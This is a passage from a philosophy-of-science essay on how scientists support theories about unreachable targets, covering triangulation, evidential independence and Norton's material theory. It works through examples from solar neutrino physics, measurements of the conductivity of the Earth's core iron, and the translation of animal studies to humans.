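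*Beyond the limits of analogue experiments*, a talk from the University of Geneva at a 2022 conference, makes the related objection that someone who trusts induction can still doubt that two particular systems are of the same type, and can ask for independent support for that assumption. Evans and Thébault would presumably agree, since triangulation is meant to provide that support. It is harder to know what to say when nobody can find any.

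We could improve the definition by calling a doubt reasonable if someone who accepts ordinary scientific reasoning has a specific reason for it, whether or not anyone can remove it. The definition would then leave open whether triangulation can remove every reasonable doubt. For some targets, a large and reasonable doubt might remain whatever anyone did, and theories about those targets would not be well supported even if the experiments were good.

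### What a second line of evidence is worth

Researchers used the word "triangulation" long before Evans and Thébault did, usually for the simpler practice of supporting one conclusion with several different kinds of evidence. The best-known example in physics is Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Around 1910, Perrin compared estimates based on seemingly unrelated phenomena, including the jittering of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. The estimates fell between about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 7.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> (the modern value is 6.02 × 10<sup>23</sup>), and their agreement helped persuade physicists and chemists that molecules exist.

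Alison Wylie has written about the same practice in archaeology. Archaeologists interpret different remains using knowledge from different sciences, so a mistake in one science need not affect the rest. But evidence can look more independent than it is. For example, if someone dates a wooden building by both tree rings and radiocarbon, an error in the tree-ring record could shift both dates, because specialists convert radiocarbon measurements into calendar years using a curve built largely from tree rings.

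In *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016) explain that two methods are independent only if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, the result of one tells us nothing more about the result of the other. Their results will still tend to agree, but only because both depend on the phenomenon. Methods that work by different causal processes are likely to meet this condition, since whatever disturbs one usually won't affect the other.

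For example, a hypothesis might start with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Two independent methods each give a positive result 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. One positive result raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 0.69. A positive result from the second method raises the odds to 81 to 4, a probability of 0.95.

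Now suppose that half the time the second method merely repeats the first, perhaps because it sometimes uses the same clock. After a positive first result, the probability of a positive second result is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95$$

if the hypothesis is true, and

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$$

if it is false. The second result's likelihood ratio is then only 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, and the probability rises to 0.80 instead of 0.95.

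An error that all the methods share is worse still. Suppose that the methods are otherwise independent, but there is a 5% chance that something makes all of them positive whether or not the hypothesis is true. For *n* positive results out of *n*, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.9^n}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1^n}$$

The table gives the probability of the hypothesis in each case.

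| Positive results | Independent methods | Each later method repeats the first half the time | 5% chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

If the methods are independent, three agreeing results raise the probability that the effect is real above 0.99. If each later method repeats the first method's result half the time, it takes eight. If the shared error is possible, the probability never reaches 0.79, and further agreement after the third result lowers it. This is because a method that works properly misses a true effect one time in ten, so a long run without a miss increasingly suggests the shared error.

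The best argument for checking kinds of reasoning as well as collecting evidence is that inferences can share an error. If every inference from source to target assumes that the two are alike in some respect, and they are not, adding more such inferences will not remove the error, but checking the assumption might. If scientists could reduce the chance of the shared error from 5% to 0.5%, three positive results would give a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.78.

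Some philosophers doubt that using several methods is ever better than using one. Robert Hudson argues that a reliable method does not need others, and that combining unreliable methods achieves nothing. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that support comes in degrees, and a simple calculation supports their view. If five independent methods each give the right answer only 60% of the time, and all five give a positive result, they raise the probability of a hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.65.

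### Judging independence

It can be hard to know whether two methods share an error. Jacob Stegenga objects that we would have to identify the doubtful assumptions behind each method, and that there is no general rule for doing so. Kuorikoski and Marchionni think scientists can manage without a general rule or a complete list, because they can investigate particular methods. They can calibrate a method against something they already know, or change the phenomenon and see whether the readings change with it.

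One example is functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain. For a long time, researchers were suspicious of it because nobody fully understood the physics behind its signal. They came to trust it after experimenters electrically stimulated a macaque's brain and found a reliable connection between the stimulation and the images.

Whether two methods are independent also depends on the question. Functional MRI and MEG, a technique that tracks the electric currents between brain cells, use different physical processes, so they provide fairly independent evidence about which area of the brain is active. But to infer which mental function someone is using, researchers using either method rely on the same hypotheses about which functions belong to which areas, so the two methods are not independent evidence on that question.

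Varying one part of an experiment removes only the errors connected with that part. Pollen grains jitter when they float in water, and physicists now explain the jitter by collisions with molecules. Jonah Schupbach points out that if someone tries several types of pollen and they all jitter, the cause could still be a vital force in every type or something odd about the liquid. Kuorikoski and Marchionni agree, and regard Perrin's wide range of methods as a better example of triangulation because few errors could have affected all of them.

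It is less clear how to apply this to uniformity principles. Kuorikoski and Marchionni's account is about the causal processes that produce data, and they say that independence has to mean something else when evidence bears on a theory. A principle about place involves no instrument, such as a clock, that might introduce an error. Evans and Thébault ask for "distinct and independent" kinds of reasoning but give no test for independence. They also use "inductive triangulation" loosely, applying it, for instance, to checking Galileo's telescope on other objects and to observing Venus again at another time of year in case it was first observed at an untypical point in its orbit. These are good checks, but they are more like varying the pollen than supporting one uniformity principle with another.

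The closest equivalent of the test for methods is probably to ask whether anything that made one principle fail would also make the other fail. In astronomy, it often might. Light from a galaxy a billion light years away left it a billion years ago. If that light showed a different value for some constant of nature, astronomers could not tell from that galaxy alone whether the constant varied with place or with time. Observing distant objects therefore tests the two principles together.

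The principle that different kinds of system behave alike is often hard to test directly. For example, physicists sometimes use clouds of cold atoms to stand in for liquid helium. *How to engineer a quantum wavefunction* (2021) points out that they could establish that the atoms are a good substitute by experimenting on both systems in the same setting and comparing the outcomes. But they usually turn to the atoms because they cannot experiment on the helium under the conditions that interest them, so they need other support for the substitution.

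### Joining two good inferences

An inference about a remote target may combine two steps, one from systems we can reach to systems we cannot, and one from one kind of system to another. Evans and Thébault reply to the charge that arguments from laboratory black holes are circular by arguing that if each step is permissible on its own, a critic needs a reason to forbid combining them. They add that as long as our inferences obey classical logic, we have to accept the combination.

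In deduction, if A guarantees B and B guarantees C, then A guarantees C. Inductive support does not always carry over in this way, as rolling a fair die shows. Before anyone looks at the die, the chance that it shows 2 or 3 is one third. Learning that it shows 1 or 2 raises that chance to one half, so {1,2} supports {2,3}. In the same way, {2,3} supports {3,4}. But {1,2} rules out {3,4}.

Stronger support does not necessarily help. If we learn that the die shows 1, 2 or 3, there is a two-thirds chance that it shows 2, 3 or 4. If we learn that it shows 2, 3 or 4, there is a two-thirds chance that it shows 3, 4 or 5. Both chances exceed the 0.5 threshold for "well supported". Yet learning that the die shows 1, 2 or 3 lowers the chance of 3, 4 or 5 from one half to one third.

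The trouble is that the steps work for different reasons. {1,2} supports {2,3} because the number might be 2, and {2,3} supports {3,4} because it might be 3. Similarly, material A could resemble B because they contain the same impurity, while B resembles C because they have the same crystal structure. An effect that the impurity causes in A will probably occur in B but may well not occur in C.

There is a condition under which joining the steps does work. Let *E* be the evidence, *M* the middle claim and *H* the conclusion. Suppose that once we know whether *M* is true, *E* makes no further difference to the probability of *H*. Then

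$$P(H \mid E) - P(H) = \big[P(M \mid E) - P(M)\big] \times \big[P(H \mid M) - P(H \mid \text{not-}M)\big]$$

If *E* supports *M* and *M* supports *H*, both brackets are positive, so *E* supports *H*. Neither bracket can be larger than 1, so *E* cannot raise the probability of *H* by more than it raises the probability of *M*. The die example does not meet the condition, because if we already know that the die shows 2 or 3, learning that it shows 1 or 2 rules out a 3.

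Evans and Thébault worry that if combinations of justified inferences need their own justification, the demands for justification will never end, because we can divide uniformity principles as finely as we like. But scientists can ask whether a particular pair of steps works for compatible reasons without asking the same about every pair. The die example shows that someone who accepts both steps can still reasonably doubt the combination, and that an appeal to logic will not remove the doubt. It does not show that two-step inferences to remote targets are bad.

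### Facts in place of principles

Norton (2026), in *Applications of small-e empiricism*, defends a material theory of induction, on which facts about the particular subject, rather than general principles, justify scientists' inductive inferences. Suppose someone measures the pressure of a gas at several densities and wants to draw a curve through the points. They will probably try a straight line first, and they may say they chose it because it is simple. Norton thinks their real reason is that they already know gas pressure is roughly proportional to density under ordinary conditions. Someone plotting the height of the tide would start with sines and cosines because they know tides rise and fall in cycles. Without such knowledge, they would have no good reason to prefer one curve to another.

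Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) argues that there are too many exceptions to the general principle that might seem to justify repeating experiments, namely that a result is probably genuine if others can reproduce it and probably spurious if they cannot. The principle worked for Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who found a bacterium in the stomachs of patients with gastritis and ulcers. In 1984 *The Lancet* could not find reviewers who believed them, because doctors assumed that bacteria could not live in stomach acid. The journal published their paper after another laboratory repeated the work with similar results, and within a few years groups around the world had found the same organism.

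Some studies finding that praying for patients helps them to recover have been replicated, but sceptics have not accepted the conclusion because they do not believe that prayer could have such an effect. Scientists also sometimes discount failed replications. When the physicist Miller got a result that contradicted relativity and an earlier experiment, supporters of the earlier experiment continued to accept its result because they became convinced that Miller had not eliminated confounding effects.

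Norton explains these cases by two kinds of background fact that scientists need to infer a real effect from a result. They need to know that the effect could occur under the conditions of the experiment and that nothing else produced the result. Repeating the experiment helps only with the second, by ruling out other causes that change between attempts. OPERA's second run did not expose the bad connection because the connection had not changed since the first.

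On this view, "iron resembles other iron" is a rough summary of many facts. It is true of some properties under some conditions and false of others, and only someone who knows about iron can say which. Norton claims that Hume's problem then disappears, because it is about universal rules of induction and there are none. But scientists also learn the background facts by induction, so those facts need support from further facts, and the regress seems to return. Norton replies that the results of a mature science support each other in a network instead of resting on a foundation, and that the circularity in this network is harmless.

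The material theory is unlikely to satisfy a sceptic. *Hume, Norton, and Induction without Rules* (2010) distinguishes describing how scientists reason from showing that they reason well, and the theory seems stronger as a description. A sceptic can agree that knowledge of gases explains why people choose a straight line and still ask why gases should behave the same way tomorrow.

For experiments on remote targets, though, the material theory has a practical advantage. Geophysicists can find out what the conduction of heat in iron depends on, whether those conditions hold in the core, and whether the evidence that they hold could share an error with the measurement of the foil, whereas nobody has a good way to decide whether reasoning about place is independent of reasoning about kind. Evans and Thébault could accept much of this, since they say that how far anyone can reduce a doubt depends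 on the details of the experiment, the two systems and the theories involved. Scientists would then use their uniformity principles to decide where to look for support, and the facts they found would determine how much support they had.

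## Stars and the Earth's core

Physicists cannot reach the cores of the Sun and the Earth, but they can work with the same kinds of matter in the laboratory. Evans and Thébault use stars as their main example of how experiments have established a theory about an unreachable place. They mention the iron in the Earth's core more briefly, although it is the more difficult case.

### Hydrogen into helium

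Stars like the Sun shine because hydrogen nuclei, which are single protons, fuse into helium in their cores. Physicists call the production of elements in stars stellar nucleosynthesis. About 99% of the Sun's fusion follows the proton–proton chain, according to Acharya, Aliotta and colleagues (2024), in *Solar fusion III*, a review of the reaction rates by 50 or so specialists. The main branch of the chain has three steps:

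1. Two protons fuse and one of them turns into a neutron. This makes deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and releases a positron and a neutrino.
2. The deuterium captures another proton and becomes helium-3, releasing a gamma ray.
3. Two helium-3 nuclei fuse into ordinary helium-4 and release two protons.

Some helium-3 nuclei fuse with helium-4 instead and make beryllium-7. Most of this beryllium captures an electron and gives off a neutrino. A little of it captures a proton and becomes boron-8, which decays and gives off a much more energetic neutrino. Only about one in ten thousand of the Sun's neutrinos comes from boron-8, but these are the easiest to detect.

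The other 1% of the Sun's fusion follows the carbon–nitrogen–oxygen cycle. A carbon nucleus captures four protons one after another, turning into nitrogen and oxygen, then releases a helium nucleus and becomes carbon again. Carbon nuclei repel protons more strongly than protons repel each other, so the cycle needs a hotter core. The cycle is the main source of energy in stars more massive than the Sun (*First detection of CNO neutrinos with Borexino*, 2021).

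Nobody can see what happens in the Sun's core, because all the light that leaves the Sun comes from its surface layers. A gamma ray released in the core travels about a centimetre before it interacts with the surrounding plasma. The energy takes tens of thousands of years to reach the surface, according to *After 60 years, here comes the Sun* (Cabrera, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Neutrinos hardly interact with matter, so they leave the core at once and reach the Earth about eight minutes later.

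### Evidence from outside the core

Long before anyone detected a solar neutrino, astronomers could rule out many ideas about what powers the stars. Evans and Thébault describe two constraints that ruled out most of them.

The abundance of the elements is one check on which reactions could power stars. Astronomers know from spectra which elements are present at the surfaces of stars and in the gas between them. If a proposed reaction would fill space with by-products that astronomers do not find there, it cannot be the main source of starlight. George Gamow's proposals of the 1930s had this problem because they implied the wrong amounts of lithium, beryllium and helium isotopes.

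The other constraint is how long stars last. Astronomers plot the brightness of stars against their surface temperature to work out how stars age. The stars in a globular cluster probably formed at about the same time, so comparing them shows how long stars of different masses live. A proposed reaction has to run at a rate that matches those lifetimes at the temperatures astronomers infer for the core. Some early proposals would have used up a star's fuel too fast and others too slowly. Hans Bethe and Charles Critchfield proposed the proton–proton chain in 1938, and Bethe and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed the carbon cycle at about the same time. Both had suitable rates and left no unwanted by-products.

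These constraints are not fully independent of the theory or of each other. As Evans and Thébault acknowledge, astronomers already assume something about fusion when they interpret the plot of brightness against temperature, and they rely partly on a working theory of nucleosynthesis to explain where interstellar elements came from. A mistake about fusion could therefore have distorted both lines of evidence. This makes laboratory reaction rates especially valuable, because measuring them doesn't require a theory of stars.

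### Which rates physicists have measured

Protons repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide fast enough to have some chance of tunnelling through the repulsion. Few particles in the core are that fast. The rate of a reaction at temperature *T* is therefore proportional to

$$\int_0^\infty S(E)\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{b}{\sqrt{E}}-\frac{E}{k_BT}\right]dE$$

Here *E* is the energy of the collision and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. The term with *b* describes the electrical repulsion, which makes slow collisions useless, and the last term describes how rare fast particles are. *S*(*E*), the S-factor, contains the nuclear physics and usually changes only gently with energy. The exponential is largest at

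$$E_0=\left(\frac{b\,k_BT}{2}\right)^{2/3}$$

which is roughly the energy at which most of the fusion happens. For two protons in the Sun's core it is about 6 keV (thousand electronvolts). Experiments at such low energies are difficult because reactions are so rare that radiation from space can drown them out. LUNA, an accelerator laboratory in the same mountain as OPERA, avoids most of that radiation by being underground. The table gives the value of *E*<sub>0</sub> for a core at 15.5 million degrees.

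| Reaction | *E*<sub>0</sub> in the Sun | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proton + proton | 6 keV | Calculation |
| Deuterium + proton | 7 keV | Measurements down to solar energies |
| Helium-3 + helium-3 | 22 keV | Measurements down to solar energies |
| Helium-3 + helium-4 | 23 keV | Measurements from 93 keV upwards, extended with theory |
| Beryllium-7 + proton | 18 keV | Measurements at higher energies, extended with theory |

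Nobody has measured the reaction that starts the chain. It requires the weak nuclear force to turn a proton into a neutron during the collision, and its S-factor is about 10<sup>25</sup> times smaller than that of the reaction between two helium-3 nuclei, so no laboratory can produce enough of these events to measure.

The calculation still relies on experiments. Tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, decays through the same force, and physicists use its measured decay rate to set a quantity that their theory of the proton reaction doesn't determine. Acharya and colleagues compare several theoretical methods, whose results agree closely, and recommend a value with an uncertainty of 1.5%.

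A second method helped expose a mistake in an earlier calculation of that number. The calculation, published in 2013, included a contribution of about 1% from protons with some sideways motion relative to each other. Physicists using a different method later found that this contribution was negligible, and the first team then found a mistake in its computer programs. But when the accepted value of a constant of the weak force changed by less than half a percent, all the calculated rates rose by about 1%, because every method used that constant. Acharya and colleagues therefore widened their uncertainty to allow for another shift of that kind.

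Physicists also have to correct the measured rates for the effects of electrons. A laboratory target consists of whole atoms, whose electrons partly shield the nuclei from each other and make fusion easier. The Sun's core is a plasma, in which electrons move freely and shield the nuclei differently. Physicists must also extrapolate the helium-3 and helium-4 measurements from 93 keV down to about 23 keV, and one analysis gave markedly different results depending on whether it included an older set of scattering data. The helium-3 reaction has been measured at solar energies, but the reviewers still added an uncertainty of 4% because detectors had counted only protons above a certain energy and nobody is sure how many fell below it.

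These doubts are about the energy of the collisions, the surroundings of the nuclei and the accuracy of the measurements, not about whether protons in the Sun are like protons in an accelerator.

### The missing neutrinos

Ray Davis began looking for solar neutrinos in 1967 in the Homestake mine in South Dakota, using a detector filled with a chlorine compound. He found about a third as many as physicists had predicted.

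This was much less damaging to the theory of fusion than it sounds. Davis's detector responded mainly to boron neutrinos, which the Sun produces at a rate roughly proportional to the 22nd power of its core temperature. If the core were 5% cooler than astronomers thought, the Sun would make about 0.95<sup>22</sup>, or 32%, of the predicted boron neutrinos. A small error in the estimated temperature could therefore have explained a large shortfall even if the proton–proton chain was right.

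Physicists also proposed other explanations. Dark matter might be carrying heat out of the core. Helium-3 nuclei might fuse with each other much more readily at some low energy nobody had tested, leaving fewer to make beryllium and boron. LUNA's measurements and a later experiment at somewhat higher energies together ruled this out. Or the neutrinos might change on the way to Earth. They come in three types, called flavours, and the Sun makes only electron neutrinos, the one flavour Davis could detect.

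The temperature explanation failed once physicists had measured neutrinos from different parts of the chain. The output of beryllium neutrinos varies roughly as the tenth power of the temperature, so a core cool enough to cut the boron neutrinos to 32% should still make 60% of the beryllium ones. By the mid-1990s, experiments with water and gallium had shown that the shortfalls did not fit this pattern. (The gallium detectors have a problem of their own. When physicists tested gallium with artificial neutrino sources, they counted fewer events than they expected, and they still can't explain why.)

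The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada settled the question in 2001 and 2002. Its detector contained heavy water, which is rich in deuterium. Only an electron neutrino can turn the neutron in a deuterium nucleus into a proton, but a neutrino of any flavour can break the nucleus apart, so the physicists could count electron neutrinos and all neutrinos separately. About two thirds of the electron neutrinos had changed flavour before they arrived, and the total number of boron neutrinos matched the prediction.

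Physicists could also test the change of flavour on Earth, with antineutrinos from nuclear reactors. KamLAND, a detector in Japan, found that these changed too, so physicists had a reason to change their theory of neutrinos besides rescuing their theory of the Sun. With less than 60 days of reactor data, JUNO, a newer detector in China, measured the two main quantities that govern the change about 1.6 times as precisely as all earlier experiments combined. Cabrera and colleagues expect that uncertainty about what happens to neutrinos on their way to Earth will soon hardly matter for studying the Sun.

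Borexino, a detector at Gran Sasso that ran from 2007 to 2021, measured neutrinos from every branch of the proton–proton chain except a very rare one, whose neutrinos remain undetected. It used a liquid that gives off light when a neutrino strikes an electron. The liquid had to be extremely pure because radioactivity produces similar flashes. Borexino measured the beryllium neutrinos to within 2.7%, which is more precise than the prediction, and the neutrinos from the first step of the chain to within 11%.

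*Experimental evidence of neutrinos produced in the CNO fusion cycle* (2020) reported the Borexino team's first detection of neutrinos from the carbon–nitrogen–oxygen cycle. Physicists had believed in this cycle for some 80 years without direct evidence that it occurs in a star. *Borexino results on neutrinos from the Sun and Earth* (2021) reports that the measurement fits the expectation that the cycle supplies about 1% of the Sun's energy. The cycle should dominate in heavier stars, but astronomers still have to infer its role there from the Sun and from reaction rates measured in the laboratory.

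### Did the theory need neutrinos?

Evans and Thébault hold that the theory of stellar nucleosynthesis was well supported before anyone detected solar neutrinos, and that their detection established it. They take this as evidence that scientists can gain experimental knowledge of things they do not manipulate or access.

The part about good support seems right, at least for the broad claim that stars fuse hydrogen into helium by these two routes. Nearly all of physicists' explanations for Davis's shortfall assumed that claim. They disagreed about the temperature of the core, one of the reaction rates or the behaviour of neutrinos. A more detailed model of the Sun, one that gives its core temperature to within about a percent, had weaker support. For decades it had failed its only direct test, and nobody could be sure whether the error was in the model of the Sun or in the theory of neutrinos.

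The part about establishing the theory is harder to use against the view that access matters. By Evans and Thébault's own account, the remaining doubt disappeared when physicists gained access to the core. The history shows that scientists can have good reason to believe a theory about a place from which they have detected nothing, but not that they could have removed almost all reasonable doubt without detecting something from it. Perhaps better laboratory measurements of reaction rates and more observations of stars would eventually have been enough, but we can't tell from this case because physicists detected the neutrinos first.

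Sound waves, like neutrinos, carry information about the Sun's core. The waves travel through the whole Sun and make its surface oscillate, and astronomers use the frequencies to calculate the speed of sound inside. This speed is known to within a few tenths of a percent across much of the interior, although the waves are least informative about the innermost part. The measurements reveal the Sun's structure, not its nuclear reactions, but they can show that a model has the wrong temperature or density.

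Evans and Thébault give a good reason to think that access to the Sun's core was not enough on its own. Physicists can learn little about the Sun from a count of neutrinos until they combine it with laboratory results. To infer the core temperature from the number of boron neutrinos, for example, they need to know how quickly beryllium captures protons and how many neutrinos change flavour. Cabrera and colleagues report that the boron neutrinos fix the temperature to within about 0.7%, and that uncertainty about the nuclear reactions limits this precision.

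They also point out that the core still cannot be observed with light, so the established theory includes claims about gamma rays that nobody has detected or is likely to. The second step of the proton–proton chain is a good example. Deuterium in the core captures a proton almost immediately and releases 5.5 million electronvolts as a gamma ray. Almost every neutrino from the first step is therefore followed moments later by one such gamma ray, so physicists can use the neutrinos to count gamma rays they will never see.

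But they can do so only because the unseen gamma rays come from the same chain of reactions as the neutrinos they detect, and because they have observed deuterium capturing protons in the laboratory. A system that cannot be observed with light is much easier to study than one that cannot be observed by any means. Physicists who study the radiation that black holes should emit have no such second signal to detect.

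The Sun's light shows how much power the core must have been producing tens of thousands of years ago, while neutrinos show how much it is producing now. Borexino's count of neutrinos from the first step of fusion agrees with the light to within about 10%, which supports the assumption that the Sun is steady. A more precise count would test that assumption better. Astronomers predict the number of these neutrinos to within 0.6%, but only by adjusting their models to match the Sun's brightness, so the prediction depends on the same assumption. Cabrera and colleagues think that measuring the number that precisely will take a new kind of detector, because radioactive carbon in liquids like Borexino's hides most of the signal.

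The largest open question about the Sun's interior is what it is made of. Elements heavier than helium make up less than 2% of the Sun's mass, but they strongly affect how easily radiation passes through it. In the 2000s, astronomers using better models of the Sun's atmosphere concluded that the Sun contains less carbon, nitrogen and oxygen than they had thought. With the lower amounts, solar models no longer match the sound waves. One group has since argued for higher amounts again, and measurements of neutrinos from the carbon cycle also fit those better, but only at about two standard deviations, which is far from decisive. Alternatively, the lower amounts may be right, and the models may be wrong about how much radiation hot, dense matter absorbs. Physicists have made few measurements of this absorption, usually under conditions that differ from the Sun's.

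### Two measurements of the same metal

The same kinds of doubt are much larger for the Earth's core. Geophysicists want to know how well the core conducts heat because this affects the history of the Earth's magnetic field, which comes from molten iron alloy moving in the outer core. If the alloy conducts heat very well, much of the heat can leave without moving the metal, so the core has to lose heat faster to keep the metal churning. A core that has always lost heat that fast would have started to form its solid inner part recently.

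In 2016 two teams published measurements that disagreed widely. Konôpková and colleagues used lasers to heat an iron foil from both sides to at least 1,600 kelvin, then warmed one side by a few hundred degrees more with a short pulse. The heat from the pulse took a few millionths of a second to cross the foil, and the team used its delay and weakening to work out how well the iron conducted heat. They estimated that pure iron at the top of the core has a conductivity of 33 watts per metre per kelvin, give or take 7. Allowing for the lighter elements in the core lowered this to about 25.

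Kenji Ohta and colleagues measured electrical resistance instead. As Physics Today's *Experiments relating to Earth's inner core raise questions about its age* describes, they squeezed iron wires between diamonds, heated them with lasers and measured how well they carried a current. Electrons carry most of the heat in a metal as well as the current, so physicists can convert one conductivity into the other with the Wiedemann–Franz law:

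$$k = L\,T\,\sigma$$

Here *k* is the thermal conductivity, *T* the temperature, σ the electrical conductivity and *L* the Lorenz number. Ohta's team arrived at about 226 for pure iron at the top of the core, nearly seven times the other team's figure, and about 90 for the alloy. The inner core could be no more than about 700 million years old with the higher value, but could be as old as the magnetic field with the lower one.

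The Lorenz number, which nobody had measured for iron under these conditions, can explain only part of the disagreement. The standard theoretical value is 2.44 × 10<sup>−8</sup> watt-ohms per square kelvin, while Konôpková and colleagues preferred 1.9 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, based on experiments. Using their value would only lower Ohta's figure for pure iron from 226 to about 176, so something else must have affected at least one of the measurements.

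Other results fell in between. Saha and Mukherjee (2016), in *A new Measurement of Thermal Conductivity of Iron at high pressures*, worked out how much laser power an iron foil absorbed and got a conductivity of about 52 at pressures close to those at the top of the core. Theorists who included the scattering of electrons off each other, which many earlier calculations had left out, obtained about 97 for pure iron. This scattering also changes the Lorenz number. *Thermal conductivity and electrical resistivity of solid iron at Earth's core conditions* (2017) compares a calculation that includes it with direct measurements and finds good agreement at 2,000 kelvin but poor agreement above 2,400, and the core is hotter than both of these temperatures.

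The most informative recent result comes from a group that includes Alexander Goncharov, who also contributed to the low 2016 value. Edmund, Dobrosavljevic and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Thermal Conductivity of Iron at Earth's Core-Mantle Boundary*, measured iron at up to 135 gigapascals and 3,000 kelvin and used X-rays to determine the sample's shape under pressure. They say the shape is the largest source of uncertainty in such measurements. Their new value for pure iron is between 60 and 80.

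The shape matters so much because the time heat takes to cross a foil increases with the square of the thickness, and so does the conductivity inferred from a given delay. If a foil were 1.4 times as thick as the experimenters believed, they would report half the true conductivity. The 2016 team had measured the thickness with light and checked it against the known compressibility of iron. Even so, the bottom of the new range exceeds their estimate by almost four times their stated uncertainty, so their allowance for error was probably too small, as OPERA's was.

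Edmund and colleagues still call their result low, but it overlaps with the lower theoretical and electrical estimates. The dispute is not over. *The Heat is On* (2026), a review of how heat moves through planets, gives a range of 35 to 180 for published conductivities at the top of the core, and says recent experiments point to higher values than geophysicists used to expect.

### What geophysicists doubted

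Nobody in the dispute suggested that iron in the Earth's core might behave differently from laboratory iron under the same conditions. Yet Evans and Thébault use the 2016 experiment as an example when they try to reduce this doubt by inductive triangulation. Triangulation may well reduce it, but it would not have shown whether the conductivity was 33 or 226. That was what geophysicists were unsure about, and X-rays did more to reduce their uncertainty.

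Evans and Thébault come closer to what mattered when they appeal to the calibration of the laboratory conditions, because iron changes its crystal structure under pressure. In the foil experiment, it had one structure below about 50 gigapascals, another above about 80, and probably a mixture in between. Only the high-pressure measurements were a good guide to iron deep in the Earth.

The core's composition is another source of doubt. Its iron contains perhaps 5 to 10% nickel and an unknown mixture of lighter elements such as silicon, oxygen, sulphur, carbon and hydrogen. These get in the way of the electrons and reduce the conductivity. Konôpková and colleagues allowed for a reduction of 10 to 40%. In *Low thermal conductivity of iron-silicon alloys at Earth's core conditions*, Hsieh, Goncharov and colleagues (2020) measured an alloy in which 15% of the atoms were silicon and found that it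 conducted heat substantially less well than pure iron. *Order-Disorder in Fe-Si Alloys* (2025) calculates that, at the pressure and temperature of the inner core, doubling the share of silicon from 12.5% to 25% lowers the conductivity by about 30%.

Geophysicists can work out the pressure in the core quite well from the Earth's mass and from earthquake waves, but they are less sure of the temperature. They estimate it from the melting point of iron, since the boundary between the liquid outer core and the solid inner core must be at the melting point of the alloy there. One experiment with electrically heated iron put the melting point of the pure metal at that depth at about 5,500 kelvin. Another group, whose work is reported in *High-Power Laser Facility probes iron at the Earth's core conditions*, melted iron with a laser-driven shock, measured 5,340 kelvin at 240 gigapascals, and extrapolated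 to 6,200 kelvin for that depth. The foil experiments stopped well short of either estimate. The 2016 team also applied results from solid foils to the liquid outer core by assuming that molten iron conducts about as well as solid iron near its melting point, a common assumption that could be wrong.

Earthquake waves are the best outside check on some of these points. Waves that shake rock from side to side cannot pass through a liquid, and they do not pass through the outer core, which indicates that it is liquid. The speed of other waves constrains the core's density, which is too low for pure iron. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-Pressure Thermal Conductivity of Iron* explains that the standard picture of a solid inner core inside a liquid alloy is based mainly on such data. These data give access to the target in Evans and Thébault's sense, and they support the choice of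 material and pressure for the experiments. But earthquake waves do not show how well the core conducts heat, so they could not settle which team was right.

Ancient magnetism provides more direct evidence about the conductivity. Magnetic minerals in old rocks show that the Earth has had a field for at least 3.4 billion years, and some researchers think 4.2 billion. Konôpková and colleagues calculated that before the inner core formed, the core had to lose heat at more than about 3.8 trillion watts to sustain a field. They compared this with an estimate of its present heat loss, 12 trillion watts, give or take 5 trillion. Since the core could easily have met the requirement, they considered the field's age consistent with their low value for the conductivity.

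The agreement was weak evidence, because other conductivities pass the same test. The heat required rises in proportion to the conductivity. Reducing the 2025 range of 60 to 80 for pure iron by 10 to 40% to account for lighter elements gives a requirement of roughly 4 to 9 trillion watts, still below the central estimate for today. Even Ohta's 90 for the alloy would require about 11. A high conductivity does make it harder to explain how the field survived before there was an inner core, but geophysicists have possible explanations, including a long-lived ocean of magma at the base of the mantle that could have generated a field itself. The magnetic record would be strong evidence for the low value only if the field was very unlikely to have lasted so long with a higher one. The best estimate from direct measurements has roughly doubled since 2016 and still agrees with the magnetic record.

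## From animals and trial groups to people

Medical researchers can check their extrapolations more directly than geophysicists, who cannot retrieve a piece of the Earth's core to compare with laboratory iron. If people take a treatment after researchers have tested it on rats or a few hundred volunteers, the researchers can compare its effects with the earlier results. Medicine therefore has a record of how well such extrapolations have worked.

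### How often animal results carry over

One of the largest estimates comes from *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024), which drew on 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of the 281 treatments first tried on animals more than ten years earlier, 50% reached a study in people, 40% reached a randomised trial and 5% gained approval. The team judged approval from US regulatory records and from British and Swiss medical guidelines. The approval rate was 20% for cancer, based on only 15 treatments, and 1% for diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke.

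The 5% measures how many treatments won approval, not how many animal results hold in people. Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, argues for replacing animal tests but accepts that treatments can miss approval for other reasons, such as lack of money, manufacturing problems or a badly designed trial. In about three in ten of the treatments that reached people, the first animal study came after the first human one, so researchers were not using animals to predict results in people. The sample may also make animal research look more successful than it is, because Ineichen and colleagues took their treatments from reviews about translation to humans, and scientists may write more of those in fields where a treatment has already succeeded.

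The team also reports an "86% concordance" between animal and human studies. This figure is a pooled ratio, not the share of treatments for which animal studies predicted the human result. For each of 62 well-studied treatments, the researchers divided the share of human studies with positive results by the share of animal studies with positive results, then pooled the ratios. A treatment with positive results in 80% of its animal studies and 40% of its human studies would have a ratio of 0.5, and a treatment with the opposite record would have a ratio of 2. Such analyses average ratios on a logarithmic scale, so with equal weights these two would average to 1, which indicates perfect agreement, even though the animal studies were a poor guide to the human results for both treatments.

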